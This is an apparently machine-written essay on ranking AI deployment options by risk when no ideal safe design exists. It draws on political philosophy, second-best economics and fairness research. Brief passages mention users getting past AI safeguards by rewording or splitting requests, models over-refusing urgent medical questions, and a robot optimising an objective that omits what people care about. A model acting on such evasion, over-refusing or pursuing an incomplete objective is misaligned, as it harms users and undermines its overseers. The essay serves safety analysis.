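# Ranking AI Deployments by Risk Without an Ideal Safe Design

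## What it means to rank AI deployments without an ideal design

Ranking AI deployments by risk means ordering the different ways of using an AI system from safer to less safe. Developers need such a ranking whenever they have trained a model and must decide what to do with it. For example, a company might choose among releasing the model to everyone as it is, releasing it with filters that block dangerous requests and answers, giving it only to vetted partners, or keeping it in-house for its own staff.

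None of these is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes current safeguards as useful but imperfect. Developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things, such as telling a user how to commit a crime. People get past safeguards by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Vetted partners can be careless with their passwords. Keeping the model in-house shuts out the public, but an employee could still misuse it, a thief could copy it, and the model could make mistakes on the company's machines.

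Most people would still say that the four courses differ in risk, and many would venture a partial ranking. Google DeepMind makes a limited comparison of this kind in its safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's statement that small or private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. That judgement does not seem to require a design for a perfectly safe AI. It is much less clear how far such judgements can go without one.

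### What gets ranked

Each item in such a ranking is a deployment option, meaning a model together with its safeguards, users, permissions (what it may read, change or spend), human oversight and period of use. A model available to fifty vetted laboratories is a different option from the same model available to anyone with a browser.

Ranking models without considering their deployment leaves out much of what determines the harm, though it would be simpler. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk properly without a defined operating envelope. She proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, for which engineers write down the specific conditions under which the car should behave properly. *CENTRY* (2026), a scheme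 for estimating and monitoring AI risk, applies similar reasoning to hardware: a great deal of computing power may be appropriate in healthcare but undesirable in an application whose risks to society outweigh its benefits.

The definition of an option should include the period of use because options change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. An application that an assessor approved in March may be a different option by June.

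Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Khlaaf distinguishes it from a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm. In one of her examples, the hazard is a language model that writes text biased against some groups. The risk is that hazard together with its severity ("critical", since incitement or discrimination may injure several people) and its likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten). One option could be fifty times likelier to cause harm than another in the same likelihood band, so a risk table of this kind can support only a coarse ranking.

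The feasible set contains the deployment options open to whoever is deciding, including not deploying. It excludes any design that nobody yet knows how to build, however good that design would be.

### Two ideals from safety research

One proposed ideal is a set of values for a very powerful AI to act on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should carry out what humankind would want under better conditions, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown into the people we wish we were. He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Extrapolation extends this reasoning much further, to what people would want after more knowledge, more thought and more growing up together. The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes cohere. A strong, clear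 preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%, and where wishes scatter the AI should leave the matter open. Yudkowsky thought choosing the goal was less difficult than designing a framework that could hold a goal and would not wipe out the human species by default. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, presents the proposal as the ideal task for an autonomous superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) but advises against it for anyone's first attempt. In a note there from 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that humans of ordinary intelligence should try to implement it at all.

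Another ideal is an architecture that comes with a proof of its own safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to prove that the AI meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such work in its agenda. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded it since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which at first aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple later stopped the search for a dedicated machine-learning team because he had come to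 expect ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), reports that £18 million has gone to verification tools instead, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, and that the first applications will be in cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

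Dalrymple and colleagues grade safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Level 7 is roughly what Yudkowsky was trying to define. Engineers already routinely use much lower-level specifications, such as a requirement that a robot not collide with anything.

This scale orders approaches by how much safety each would give if somebody implemented it successfully. It doesn't rank deployments, because an implementation may not succeed. A comprehensive specification with a mistake in it could protect people less than a narrow one that works. The guarantee also weakens as the world model becomes less accurate. In a simple case that Dalrymple and colleagues work through, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is actually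 safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

### Rankings with gaps

Order theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with rankings, has exact terms for a ranking that is sound but does not cover every pair. To introduce them, suppose a parent is comparing three walking routes to school by the number of main roads the child must cross and the minutes the child spends on unlit paths. Mill Lane has two crossings and five minutes on unlit paths. The park has three crossings and ten minutes on unlit paths. The high street has four crossings and is lit all the way. The parent counts one route as at least as safe as another only if it is no worse on either measure.

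Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as safe as Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the standard properties of such a relation:

- It is reflexive if every option is at least as safe as itself.
- It is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z.
- It is complete if, for every pair, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both).

The parent's relation is reflexive and transitive but not complete. Mill Lane is safer than the park, with fewer crossings and less darkness. Between Mill Lane and the high street neither statement holds, since one has fewer crossings and the other has better light. The high street and the park fail to line up for the same reason. A consistent ranking that may leave pairs unranked like this is a partial order. (Strictly, mathematicians call a reflexive and transitive relation a preorder, and keep "partial order" for the case where two different items can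 never tie. Nothing about ranking deployments depends on the difference, so the looser usage does no harm.)

Two options are equal in safety when each is at least as safe as the other, and incomparable when neither is. People often confuse the two, but a small improvement to one option can tell them apart. Suppose the council puts up a lamp that cuts the dark stretch of Mill Lane from five minutes to four. If Mill Lane and the high street had been equally safe, Mill Lane would now be safer. It isn't, because the high street still has no dark stretch, so the two were not equally safe to begin with. A developer who mistakes incomparable options for equal ones will probably choose by cost or convenience, assuming that the choice doesn't affect safety.

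An option is maximal if no feasible alternative ranks above it, and best if it is at least as safe as every alternative. Mill Lane and the high street are both maximal, but neither is best. In a complete ranking, the two notions coincide. A partial order over a finite list always has at least one maximal option, but it may not have a best one. The ranking still helps the parent by ruling out the park, but the child has to get to school, so the parent must still choose a route. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, made the point that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging.

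Some gaps in a ranking exist only because nobody has gathered the relevant facts, which would close them in exactly one way. Others could close in several ways, depending on how the person ranking decides. Some may never close, because there is no common basis for comparing the advantages on each side, as in the Stanford entry's example of choosing between losing the pyramids at Giza and losing the giant panda. If an AI developer cannot rank vetted access against in-house use because it never tested how well partners guard their accounts, a test may settle the matter. But when one option brings more everyday fraud and another a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe, the developer may still be unable to rank them after more testing.

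"No detectable difference" is not a transitive relation. The same entry describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Anybody can taste the difference between the first cup and the last, even though nobody can taste it between neighbouring cups. Similarly, if a company showed that each release of its model was indistinguishable in risk from the one before, that would not establish that the fiftieth release is as safe as the first.

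### Safer, safe enough, and worth building

People arguing about AI deployment often treat three questions as one: whether one deployment is safer than another, whether a deployment is safe enough, and what people should ultimately build. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

Developers may argue for a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues find that safety cases for AI often become comparative, showing that the new system is no worse than some baseline. They say this is partly because AI systems are often compared with people or older software that nobody formally certified. Even a good comparison of this kind shows only that the new system is no worse than something of unknown safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises a related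 objection to standards that follow industry practice instead of absolute levels of risk. Under such standards, the least dangerous product ranks first even if every company's product is dangerous.

Whether an option is safe enough depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk above which a decision-maker rejects an option regardless of its rank. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make this question central for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They compare the problem to building a playground, where the builder can't stop children from falling but can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft so that bad injuries are rare. They want the residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards, to be limited and justified, and people to be able to revise their assessment of it. A pass mark of this kind does not produce a ranking, because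 two playgrounds can both pass while one is clearly safer.

The question of what to build is less closely related to the other two than it seems. Much safety research aims at alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. Khlaaf argues that treating a better-aligned system as safer by definition confuses a system's requirements with its safety. For example, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane for its turn, because that is what people want it to do. To be safe, it must also not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another driver brake or swerve sharply. Engineers find this second rule by studying how the car could hurt someone while doing exactly what it was built to do. Even with a complete statement of the ideal, they would still have to do this work for each option in the feasible set.

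Several of these claims are in dispute. Political philosophers disagree about whether comparisons need an ideal. John Rawls began from principles for ideal conditions, while Amartya Sen denied that comparing real alternatives requires them. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, bring Sen's criticism to computer science and treat ideals as hypotheses about how to fix a known problem. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) argues for the same change across AI ethics. Dalrymple and colleagues dispute how much tests can show. They note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation, and they would require guarantees from developers above some threshold of risk or capability. ARIA's change of course makes it less likely that gatekeepers will become the norm in time, but it does not address their complaint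 about tests. Van Lier and colleagues deny that full alignment is possible, in theory or in practice. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) denies that there is a single ideal, because three goals cannot always be pursued together: doing what developers intend, meeting an outside moral standard in real settings, and avoiding a takeover by very powerful AI. If that is right, anyone ranking deployments by their distance from the ideal has to say which ideal they mean and defend the choice.

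## Deciding whether a ranking needs an ideal as its standard

Anyone who ranks deployments without describing a perfectly safe one can expect the objection that they have no standard for calling one option safer than another. Political philosophers have debated a very similar objection about justice since the mid-2000s.

### Rawls's case for starting with the ideal

The argument began as a response to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles would govern a perfectly just society, where almost everybody accepts and follows them and neither severe poverty nor a lack of technology puts justice out of reach. To find them, he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing who in it they would be. He thought they would put equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and third the "difference principle", which allows economic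 inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Philosophers call this kind of work ideal theory. Non-ideal theory deals with which imperfect societies are less unjust, what to change in them first, and what people may do in response to injustice.

Rawls held that ideal theory comes first: theorists must choose an ideal conception of justice before turning to non-ideal theory, because that conception gives "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". Barrett (2026) surveys the debate in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* and finds three uses for the ideal in Rawls's writing: as a benchmark for judging which of two societies is more just, as a long-term target for reform, and as a gauge of which responses to injustice, such as civil disobedience, are permissible. An ideal could be useless for one of these purposes and good for another, and only its use as a benchmark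 bears directly on ranking.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen criticized the use of an ideal as the benchmark in a 2006 article and at greater length in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argued that a description of perfect justice is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for finding out which of two feasible policies is more just.

Amartya Sen used mountains to show that a ranking doesn't need an ideal as its standard. People can compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley by measuring them, without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. He made the same point about slavery. Abolitionists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did not believe that ending slavery would make the world perfectly just, and they didn't need to agree on what would. It was enough that they thought a society with slavery was intolerably unjust.

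He used paintings to show that an ideal isn't sufficient either. Even if we knew that the Mona Lisa was the best picture in the world, we still wouldn't know whether a given Picasso was better than a given Dalí. In a collection of six pictures with the Mona Lisa ranked first, the other five could still be ranked in 120 orders.

Sen had two objections to ranking other paintings by how close they come to an ideal one, such as the Mona Lisa. The first is that things can differ from an ideal in several respects at once, and a description of the ideal doesn't include how much weight to give each respect. By Rawls's own principles, a society might fall short because it censors newspapers, reserves the good jobs for one group, or leaves its poorest members worse off than they need to be. Knowing that a perfect society has none of these faults doesn't help anyone decide which is worst. The second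 objection is that the option more like the ideal isn't always the better one. A person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

Sen also doubted that people would agree on an ideal, and he illustrated this with three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. The children agree on these facts, and each can appeal to an impartial principle. Anne can say that things should go where they give the most enjoyment, Bob that the poorest should come first, and Carla that people should keep what they make. A judge with no stake might find that no single answer is the just one. The same can happen with a whole society, so the search for a perfectly just one may fail at the start.

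People whose complete rankings of societies differ can still make comparisons, because they may agree about many pairs, and those pairs form a partial ranking. They may never agree on the right tax on petrol and still agree that famine in a prosperous world is an injustice and that ending it would be an improvement. Since a partial ranking need not contain a best society, Sen concluded that "what is a just society?" is a poor starting point for a theory of justice and may not be a plausible end point either.

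### Heights and look-alikes

The mountain example is less decisive than it looks, because some comparisons do require an ideal. Barrett gives the example of a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, where the judges should rank contestants by how closely they resemble Chaplin. A judge who didn't know what Chaplin looked like couldn't do this. Similarly, a geographer who ranks mountains by their distance from the highest one has to know where Everest is.

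So the logic of comparison leaves the matter open. Justice might be like height, or it might be like resembling Chaplin, and only an argument about justice itself can show which. Barrett calls a criterion of the Chaplin kind an "ideal deviation" criterion. Applied to justice, it makes one society more just than another exactly when it lies closer, in some relevant respect, to the perfectly just one. In symbols, let d(x) be the position of society x on the relevant scale and d* the position of the ideal. Then x is more just than y exactly when

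|d(x) − d*| < |d(y) − d*|.

If justice does have this form, the ideal might come first in any of three senses:

- It has epistemic priority if nobody can tell which of two societies is more just without knowing the ideal.
- It has explanatory priority if closeness to the ideal is what makes one society more just than another, whether or not people need to think about the ideal to notice.
- It has methodological priority if theorists have to work out the ideal before they can work out general criteria for comparing imperfect societies.

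Sen's point about slavery counts against epistemic priority. Barrett thinks critics have been unfair to attack this view, because Rawls never held it. Rawls thought theorists should move back and forth between their principles and their judgements about cases, revising each until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. He treated the judgement that slavery is unjust as a fixed point in this process, so any theory of the ideal would have to agree with it.

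The claim worth attacking is explanatory priority, the view that closeness to the ideal is what makes a society more just. People can judge easy cases without a theory, but they want one for hard cases. If explanatory priority is true, anyone who wants a systematic way to settle hard cases will have to describe the ideal first. Methodological priority therefore follows fairly naturally, though a philosopher who thinks moral inquiry should proceed case by case, without general principles, could resist the step.

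### The dilemma

Barrett's argument turns on what the scale d measures. Suppose that it measures surface features, such as which institutions a society has. Then it gives wrong answers. A person whose ideal drink is gin and tonic may well prefer rum and coke to gin and coke, even though gin and coke has an ingredient in common with the ideal and rum and coke has none. The political version is more serious. If everybody in the ideal society complies with just rules, it has no need of schemes to compensate the victims of injustice. A real country that abolished its compensation schemes would resemble the ideal more closely and would be less just. (This is a second-best problem, of the kind that the economists Lipsey and Lancaster identified in markets in 1956.)

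Defenders of the benchmark can respond by changing the ideal. They might say that a perfectly just society would have compensation schemes after all, just as a healthy body has an excellent immune system. Barrett finds this ideal implausible as a benchmark, though it might suit a practical goal. If the purpose is to mark the upper limit of justice, a society where some people break just rules seems less just than one where nobody does.

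They can also keep the ideal and change the scale. If d measures how much oppression a society contains, regardless of its institutions, the country that keeps its compensation schemes now counts as closer to the ideal because it has less oppression, which is the right result. This remedy is more general, since a theorist who is confident about the ideal can always conclude that the scale is wrong. But it only works if the scale tracks something that matters fundamentally to justice. Defining distance from the ideal as "difference in degree of justice" would never give a wrong ranking, but it wouldn't explain why one society is more just than another.

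Once the scale measures something that matters, the ideal becomes redundant. If the ideal society has the least oppression possible, then d* is the lowest value on the scale, and neither d(x) − d* nor d(y) − d* can be negative. The absolute-value signs make no difference, and the condition becomes

d(x) − d* < d(y) − d*.

Adding d* to both sides leaves d(x) < d(y), which means that x has less oppression than y. Anyone who can measure the two distances can already compare the two societies directly. The same holds for something good, such as freedom, where the ideal is at the top of the scale. Barrett (2022) first developed this objection in *Deviating from the ideal*, after arguing that the existing criticisms of the benchmark were unsuccessful.

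The ideal may also be redundant at an earlier stage, when the theorist selects it. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) describes how she might do this. She imagines many possible societies, each of which puts some set of principles into practice, and keeps only those that meet certain idealistic assumptions, such as that citizens willingly comply with the rules. She then ranks these societies with an evaluative standard, which lists the values that count, such as liberty and material well-being, and how much each counts. The top-ranked society is her ideal, and its principles are her ideal theory.

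The evaluative standard must differ from the principles she is testing. Otherwise she would be recommending Rawls's principles because they do best by Rawls's principles. But if the standard does differ, she has a way of comparing societies before she has an ideal, and can apply it to the feasible ones straight away.

Wiens adds that the right trade-offs between values can depend on circumstances. Restricting certain freedoms to reduce inequality may be appropriate in a vastly unequal society but would be wrong among people who are roughly equal. A theorist who applied the weights that suit an ideal society to a real one could therefore misjudge it. Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised his first version of this argument, from 2015, and he accepts that they were largely correct. The new, more limited version concerns only what the content of an ideal theory adds to ranking feasible options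 or choosing a long-term objective, so ideals might still be informative for other purposes.

The one way out of the dilemma is for the ideal to lie somewhere in the middle of the scale, since it cancels only when it lies at an end. Suppose x stands at 3 and y at 7. If the ideal is 4, x is closer to it, but if the ideal is 6, y is closer, so nobody could rank the two without knowing where the ideal is. Barrett calls this a "sweet spot" criterion. The temperature of a bath seems to work this way. For justice to do so, there would have to be some right amount of oppression, and less would be a fault, just as more would. Barrett reports that he has never come across a plausible principle of this sort, and that none of the ideal deviation criteria proposed in the literature has this form.

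### What defenders of ideals can still say

Several philosophers think the choice between ideals and comparisons is a false one. Gilabert (2012), in *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory*, argues that Sen's contrast between the two approaches is unconvincing. He thinks political philosophers should keep pursuing ambitious theories, including theories of perfect justice, while considering carefully whether anyone could put them into practice. Hinsch (2011) also finds the opposition overstated. Sen himself gives these critics some support. He allows for a "conglomerate" theory, which both identifies the ideal and ranks imperfect societies, and he concedes that Rawls's difference principle can rank societies by how their worst-off members fare.

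Valentini goes further in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, arguing that because Rawls put his principles in strict order, they already imply that a society that violates basic liberties is more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal incomes are in the latter. She also thinks Sen's favourite examples prove too much, because people can see that arbitrary arrest is unjust without any theory at all. People need theories when their intuitions are shaky or when they disagree, for example about whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens is more unjust than one where part of the population is destitute, or whether a society with the death penalty is less just than one that has abolished it but suffers far more serious crime.

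Valentini seems right that such questions call for a theory, but it doesn't follow that the theory has to describe an ideal. In her own example, the ranking comes from the strict order of the principles, and a person who accepted that order could apply it without picturing a society that satisfies all of them. Thinking about an ideal society may have helped Rawls find the order. That would be a good reason to do ideal theory, but it would not show that comparisons depend on it. Her argument is therefore more effective against Sen's complaint that Rawls's theory is of little use for comparisons than against the charge of redundancy.

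*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a reply to Sen on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that non-ideal theory still needs ideal theory. It accepts, however, that an ideal is not enough to guide choices and that theorists should shift their priorities.

A more defensible position is that ideals are relevant to comparisons but need not come first. Barrett accepts this much, and lists García Gibson's *Utopias and comparative assessments of justice* (2016) among the works that argue for it. The best support comes from reflective equilibrium. Suppose a theorist is convinced that race would not affect anyone's prospects in a perfectly just society. Any criterion she uses to compare societies must then explain why such a society is ideal. If it can't, she has to revise either the criterion or her conviction.

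Other defenders point to the convenience of ideal cases. A. John Simmons and others argue that a theorist who assumes full compliance can work out what a principle requires without the complications that rule-breakers introduce. David Estlund has suggested that some cases are easier than others to judge by "eyeball", and it might just be that people are good at judging ideal ones. (Simmons is also known for comparing reform to mountaineering, where a climber who always heads uphill may never reach the highest peak. That argument concerns long-term targets, and it doesn't affect which of two peaks is higher.)

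Barrett replies that theorists could get the same help from imagining a dystopia. A sound criterion must rank the dystopia near the bottom, just as it must rank the ideal at the top, and historical examples test a criterion in the same way. The ideal is also a weak test by itself, since many criteria can put it at the top but rank everything below it differently. A theorist who concentrates on the ideal may settle on the criterion that explains it most neatly, even if another fits real societies better.

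Barrett says he is a party to this dispute. He claims only that defenders of ideals have not yet met the objections, not that he has proved ideals could never have priority, and he wants ideal theory to continue as one research programme among many. That seems a fair reading of where the argument stands, and it leaves someone comparing two real options no good reason to wait for an ideal.

### What "closer to the ideal AI" would have to mean

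An AI that shared people's values completely and never made a mistake in acting on them would need no filter on its answers, no log of its actions and no employee with the power to stop it. If a company can deploy an ordinary, imperfect model with either all three of these precautions or none, the deployment with none has more features in common with the ideal. It is also very likely more dangerous, because the precautions, like compensation schemes in an unjust country, are there to deal with the ways in which reality falls short of the ideal.

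The company would do better to measure something that matters, such as expected harm. Suppose it expects two serious injuries a year from the deployment with precautions and nine from the one without. The ideal AI would cause none, so each deployment's distance from the ideal is the number of injuries the company already expected, and calculating it adds no information.

The company should rank refusal rates by the harm they lead to, even though there could well be a best rate. A model that refuses too few requests will help criminals, and one that refuses too many will turn away people with urgent medical questions. A best rate somewhere in between might seem a more promising standard here than it was for justice, but the rates on either side are worse because of the harm they lead to, and less harm is always better. Distance from the best rate could even mislead the company, because refusing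 five requests too few in every hundred might be far worse than refusing five too many.

A ranking of two real deployments by which is "closer to the ideal AI" can be correct only if that phrase means something like "likely to do less harm". In that case, the company can say which deployment is likely to do less harm without referring to an ideal AI.

### Where safety differs from justice

The redundancy argument also applies to safety because its algebra requires only that the ideal be at one end of the scale, whatever the scale measures. But Barrett warns against importing conclusions from political philosophy into other fields without further argument, since ideals may have other uses there. Safety differs from justice in a few ways that matter for ranking.

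Harm has a natural zero that nobody has to work out, but it's less clear that injustice has one. Valentini argues that justice may have a cut-off point, beyond which it makes no sense to speak of a society becoming more just, whereas a utilitarian who equates justice with total welfare can always ask for more. If there is such a point, people have to work out where it lies to know when their society needs no further reform.

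Safety is a good test of Sen's claim that an ideal is not sufficient for ranking, since the ideal here is known and easy to specify. Suppose one deployment leads to three thefts of private data and three frauds a year, and another leads to five thefts and no frauds. Everyone agrees that the ideal is no thefts and no frauds. If the company measures distance from the ideal by adding up the incidents, the first deployment is 6 away and the second is 5, so the second is safer. If it uses straight-line distance, the first is about 4.2 away (the square root of 3² + 3²) and the second is still 5, so the first is safer. Even though it knows the ideal, the company still has to decide which measure to use and whether a theft and a fraud should count equally.

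Most people also want an ideal AI to be useful, not just harmless. A model that is switched off causes no harm, but it is nobody's ideal, and people may go on suffering from things it could have prevented. Because this ideal combines safety with other goals, a deployment could move closer to it by becoming more useful while its risk stayed the same or even rose. A perfectly just society, by contrast, is at least an ideal of justice, which is what the philosophers were trying to rank.

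Disagreements about justice and about AI risk also tend to differ in kind. Sen's three children agreed on all the facts but disagreed about principle. Two engineers might share the same ideal and agree on which harms are worst, yet rank two deployments in opposite orders because one expects the filters to work and the other expects users to get past them. They would have to settle this by finding out how often the filters fail, because a fuller description of the ideal AI would not settle it. The engineers also have fewer settled judgments to reason from. Hardly anyone now doubts that abolishing slavery made societies more just, but few comparisons between AI deployments are nearly as secure.

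## Checking whether closeness to an ideal design measures safety

The deployment without precautions is probably more dangerous, even though it is closer to the ideal AI. This pattern may extend beyond one example, because economists have known since the 1950s that a step towards an ideal can make things worse, and they have a general theorem about it.

### A market with two faults

Economists can list the conditions that a perfectly efficient market economy would meet. For instance, firms would compete until the price of each good fell to the cost of making one more unit, and polluters would pay for the damage they did. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy cannot meet one of these conditions, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy. An economy that meets more of the conditions may be better or worse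 off than one that meets fewer, so counting them does not show which economy is better off.

Suppose a single firm makes all the paint in a country. Buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 10 − Q. Each unit costs the firm 2 to make and does 4 worth of river damage that the firm doesn't pay for. An extra unit is worth making only if buyers value it at more than 2 + 4 = 6, so the best output for society is where 10 − Q = 6, or 4 units.

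The monopolist ignores its pollution of the river. To sell one more unit, it must lower the price of all of them, so an extra unit adds only 10 − 2Q to its revenue. It raises output until this equals its cost of 2 per unit, at Q = 4. This is exactly the right amount of paint, even though the firm overcharges its customers and pollutes for free.

A regulator now breaks up the monopoly but doesn't tax the pollution. Competition pushes the price down to 2, so output is 8 units (10 − Q = 2). Welfare is the value of the paint to buyers minus the costs of production and pollution, or 4Q − Q²/2, and it falls from 8 to 0. The regulator could instead leave the monopoly alone and tax pollution at 4 a unit. The firm's cost then rises to 6 a unit, it cuts output to 2 units, and welfare falls from 8 to 6.

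| | Pollution untaxed | Pollution taxed at 4 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 4 units, welfare 8 | 2 units, welfare 6 |
| Competition | 8 units, welfare 0 | 4 units, welfare 8 |

Correcting either fault alone makes the country worse off. The exact tie between the top-left and bottom-right cells depends on the numbers, but the general pattern appears in textbooks. *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities*, a section of a microeconomics textbook, notes that a competitive market always produces too much untaxed pollution, while a noncompetitive one may produce too much or too little.

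Whether breaking up the monopoly raises welfare depends on how much damage each unit of paint does. If each unit did only 1 worth of damage, the breakup would raise welfare from 20 to 24. If each did 2, it would make no difference. So the regulator has to know the damage before she can tell whether this step towards the ideal helps, and once she knows it, she can compare the two markets directly.

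### When a step towards the ideal does help

The theorem has an exception for parts of an economy that don't affect each other, which economists call separable. A fault in one part then gives no reason to depart from the ideal in the other. *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, by Hammerton and Patra, opens with an example that seems to be of this kind. Experts advise a person who wants to quit drinking to join Alcoholics Anonymous, avoid alcoholic friends and get rid of their whisky collection. The nearest meeting is too far away, so the person takes only the other two steps. That looks sensible, since having no whisky in the house helps whether or not they attend meetings.

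People disagree about how common such cases are. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, criticises later attempts to find general rules for piecemeal improvement. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that a typical policy change affects only a few activities with serious faults. Lipsey estimates that close to 100% of activities have such faults, and says he knows of few cases, if any, where anyone has demonstrated separability.

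The parts of an AI deployment often do affect each other. For example, a model might draft prescriptions for a doctor to approve. The model makes a mistake in 10% of them, and the doctor, who has learned to be suspicious, catches 90% of those mistakes, so 1% of prescriptions go out wrong. An upgrade then cuts the model's mistakes to 4%, but the doctor relaxes and catches only half of them, so 2% go out wrong. The deployment is now twice as dangerous, even though the model is closer to the ideal of never making a mistake.

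The theorem applies beyond markets. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, describes it as a result about maximising any function, and Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends it to the principles that political philosophers defend. But it proves less than people sometimes claim. In a blog post, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that it concerns the ideal ratios between quantities that trade off against each other. When one ideal ratio can't be achieved and the quantities aren't separable, the other ratios should change too, but it doesn't follow that every quantity should move away from its ideal level.

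Schwarz also describes a case where closeness may be a good guide. Suppose we describe states of the world by how much they contain of things that are valuable in themselves, that each thing adds to the total value separately, and that more of each is always better. Then the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. Without the last condition, if the ideal level of something is 7 but only levels below 6 are feasible, the best feasible level might be 2.

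This suggests that closeness to an ideal AI deployment is a poor measure of safety when it is based on filters, logs and accuracy. These are mostly means to an end, and their value depends on the rest of the deployment. Injuries and thefts are bad in themselves, and fewer is better. A developer could safely measure closeness by counting these harms, but then Barrett's dilemma applies, and the ideal adds nothing to the count.

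A developer who can't tell how the parts interact might still use the ideal as a rule of thumb. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended a rule like this in 1977. Suppose welfare falls more and more steeply on either side of the best setting for some policy. Faults elsewhere have moved the best setting, but the policymaker doesn't know in which direction. If she departs from the ideal rule, she is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way, and she would lose more from a wrong move than she would gain from a right one, so she should keep to the rule.

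Lipsey accepts this reasoning for a market that already follows the ideal rule. Few markets do, and the same reasoning favours leaving the others as they are. If he is right, a developer with no evidence about a precaution's effect has no reason to remove it just because an ideal AI wouldn't need it. But his argument doesn't justify doing nothing when there is evidence. Lipsey thinks economists can give useful advice on narrower questions, such as how to cut emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost, where they can check their predictions against what happens.

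### Fairness as distance from a fair world

Machine learning researchers made a version of this mistake earlier, in their work on fairness. Fazelpour and Lipton argued in 2020 that much research on fair algorithms measured unfairness as distance from an ideal. Researchers picked a statistical equality they expected in a fair world, such as equal loan approval rates for two groups, and designed algorithms to close the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton objected that this ignored how the gap arose, who was responsible for correcting it and how correcting it would affect people.

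Suppose past discrimination has left one group poorer, so that only 30 of its 100 loan applicants could repay, compared with 60 of 100 in the other group. Borrowers gain 1 from a loan they repay and lose 2 from one they default on. A bank that can tell who will repay approves 30 applicants from the poorer group and 60 from the richer one. If it instead approves 60 from each, 30 borrowers in the poorer group default. The approval rates now match those of a fair world, but the poorer group goes from a total gain of 30 to a total loss of 30.

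Different kinds of equality can also conflict. Say the bank's test is imperfect but equally accurate for both groups: it approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. In the richer group it approves 62 people, of whom 54 (87%) repay. In the poorer group it approves 41, of whom 27 (66%) repay. The error rates are equal, but an approval is a much less reliable sign of repayment in the poorer group. Computer scientists have proved that some such conflict is unavoidable when the groups' repayment rates differ and the test is imperfect. Fazelpour and Lipton reinterpret these results as a problem with imposing the statistics of a fair world on an unfair one. Under that interpretation, the results leave open whether people can make the world fairer by other means.

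### An objective that leaves something out

An AI's objective can be close to what people want and still lead to disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. They make four main assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
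- Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.

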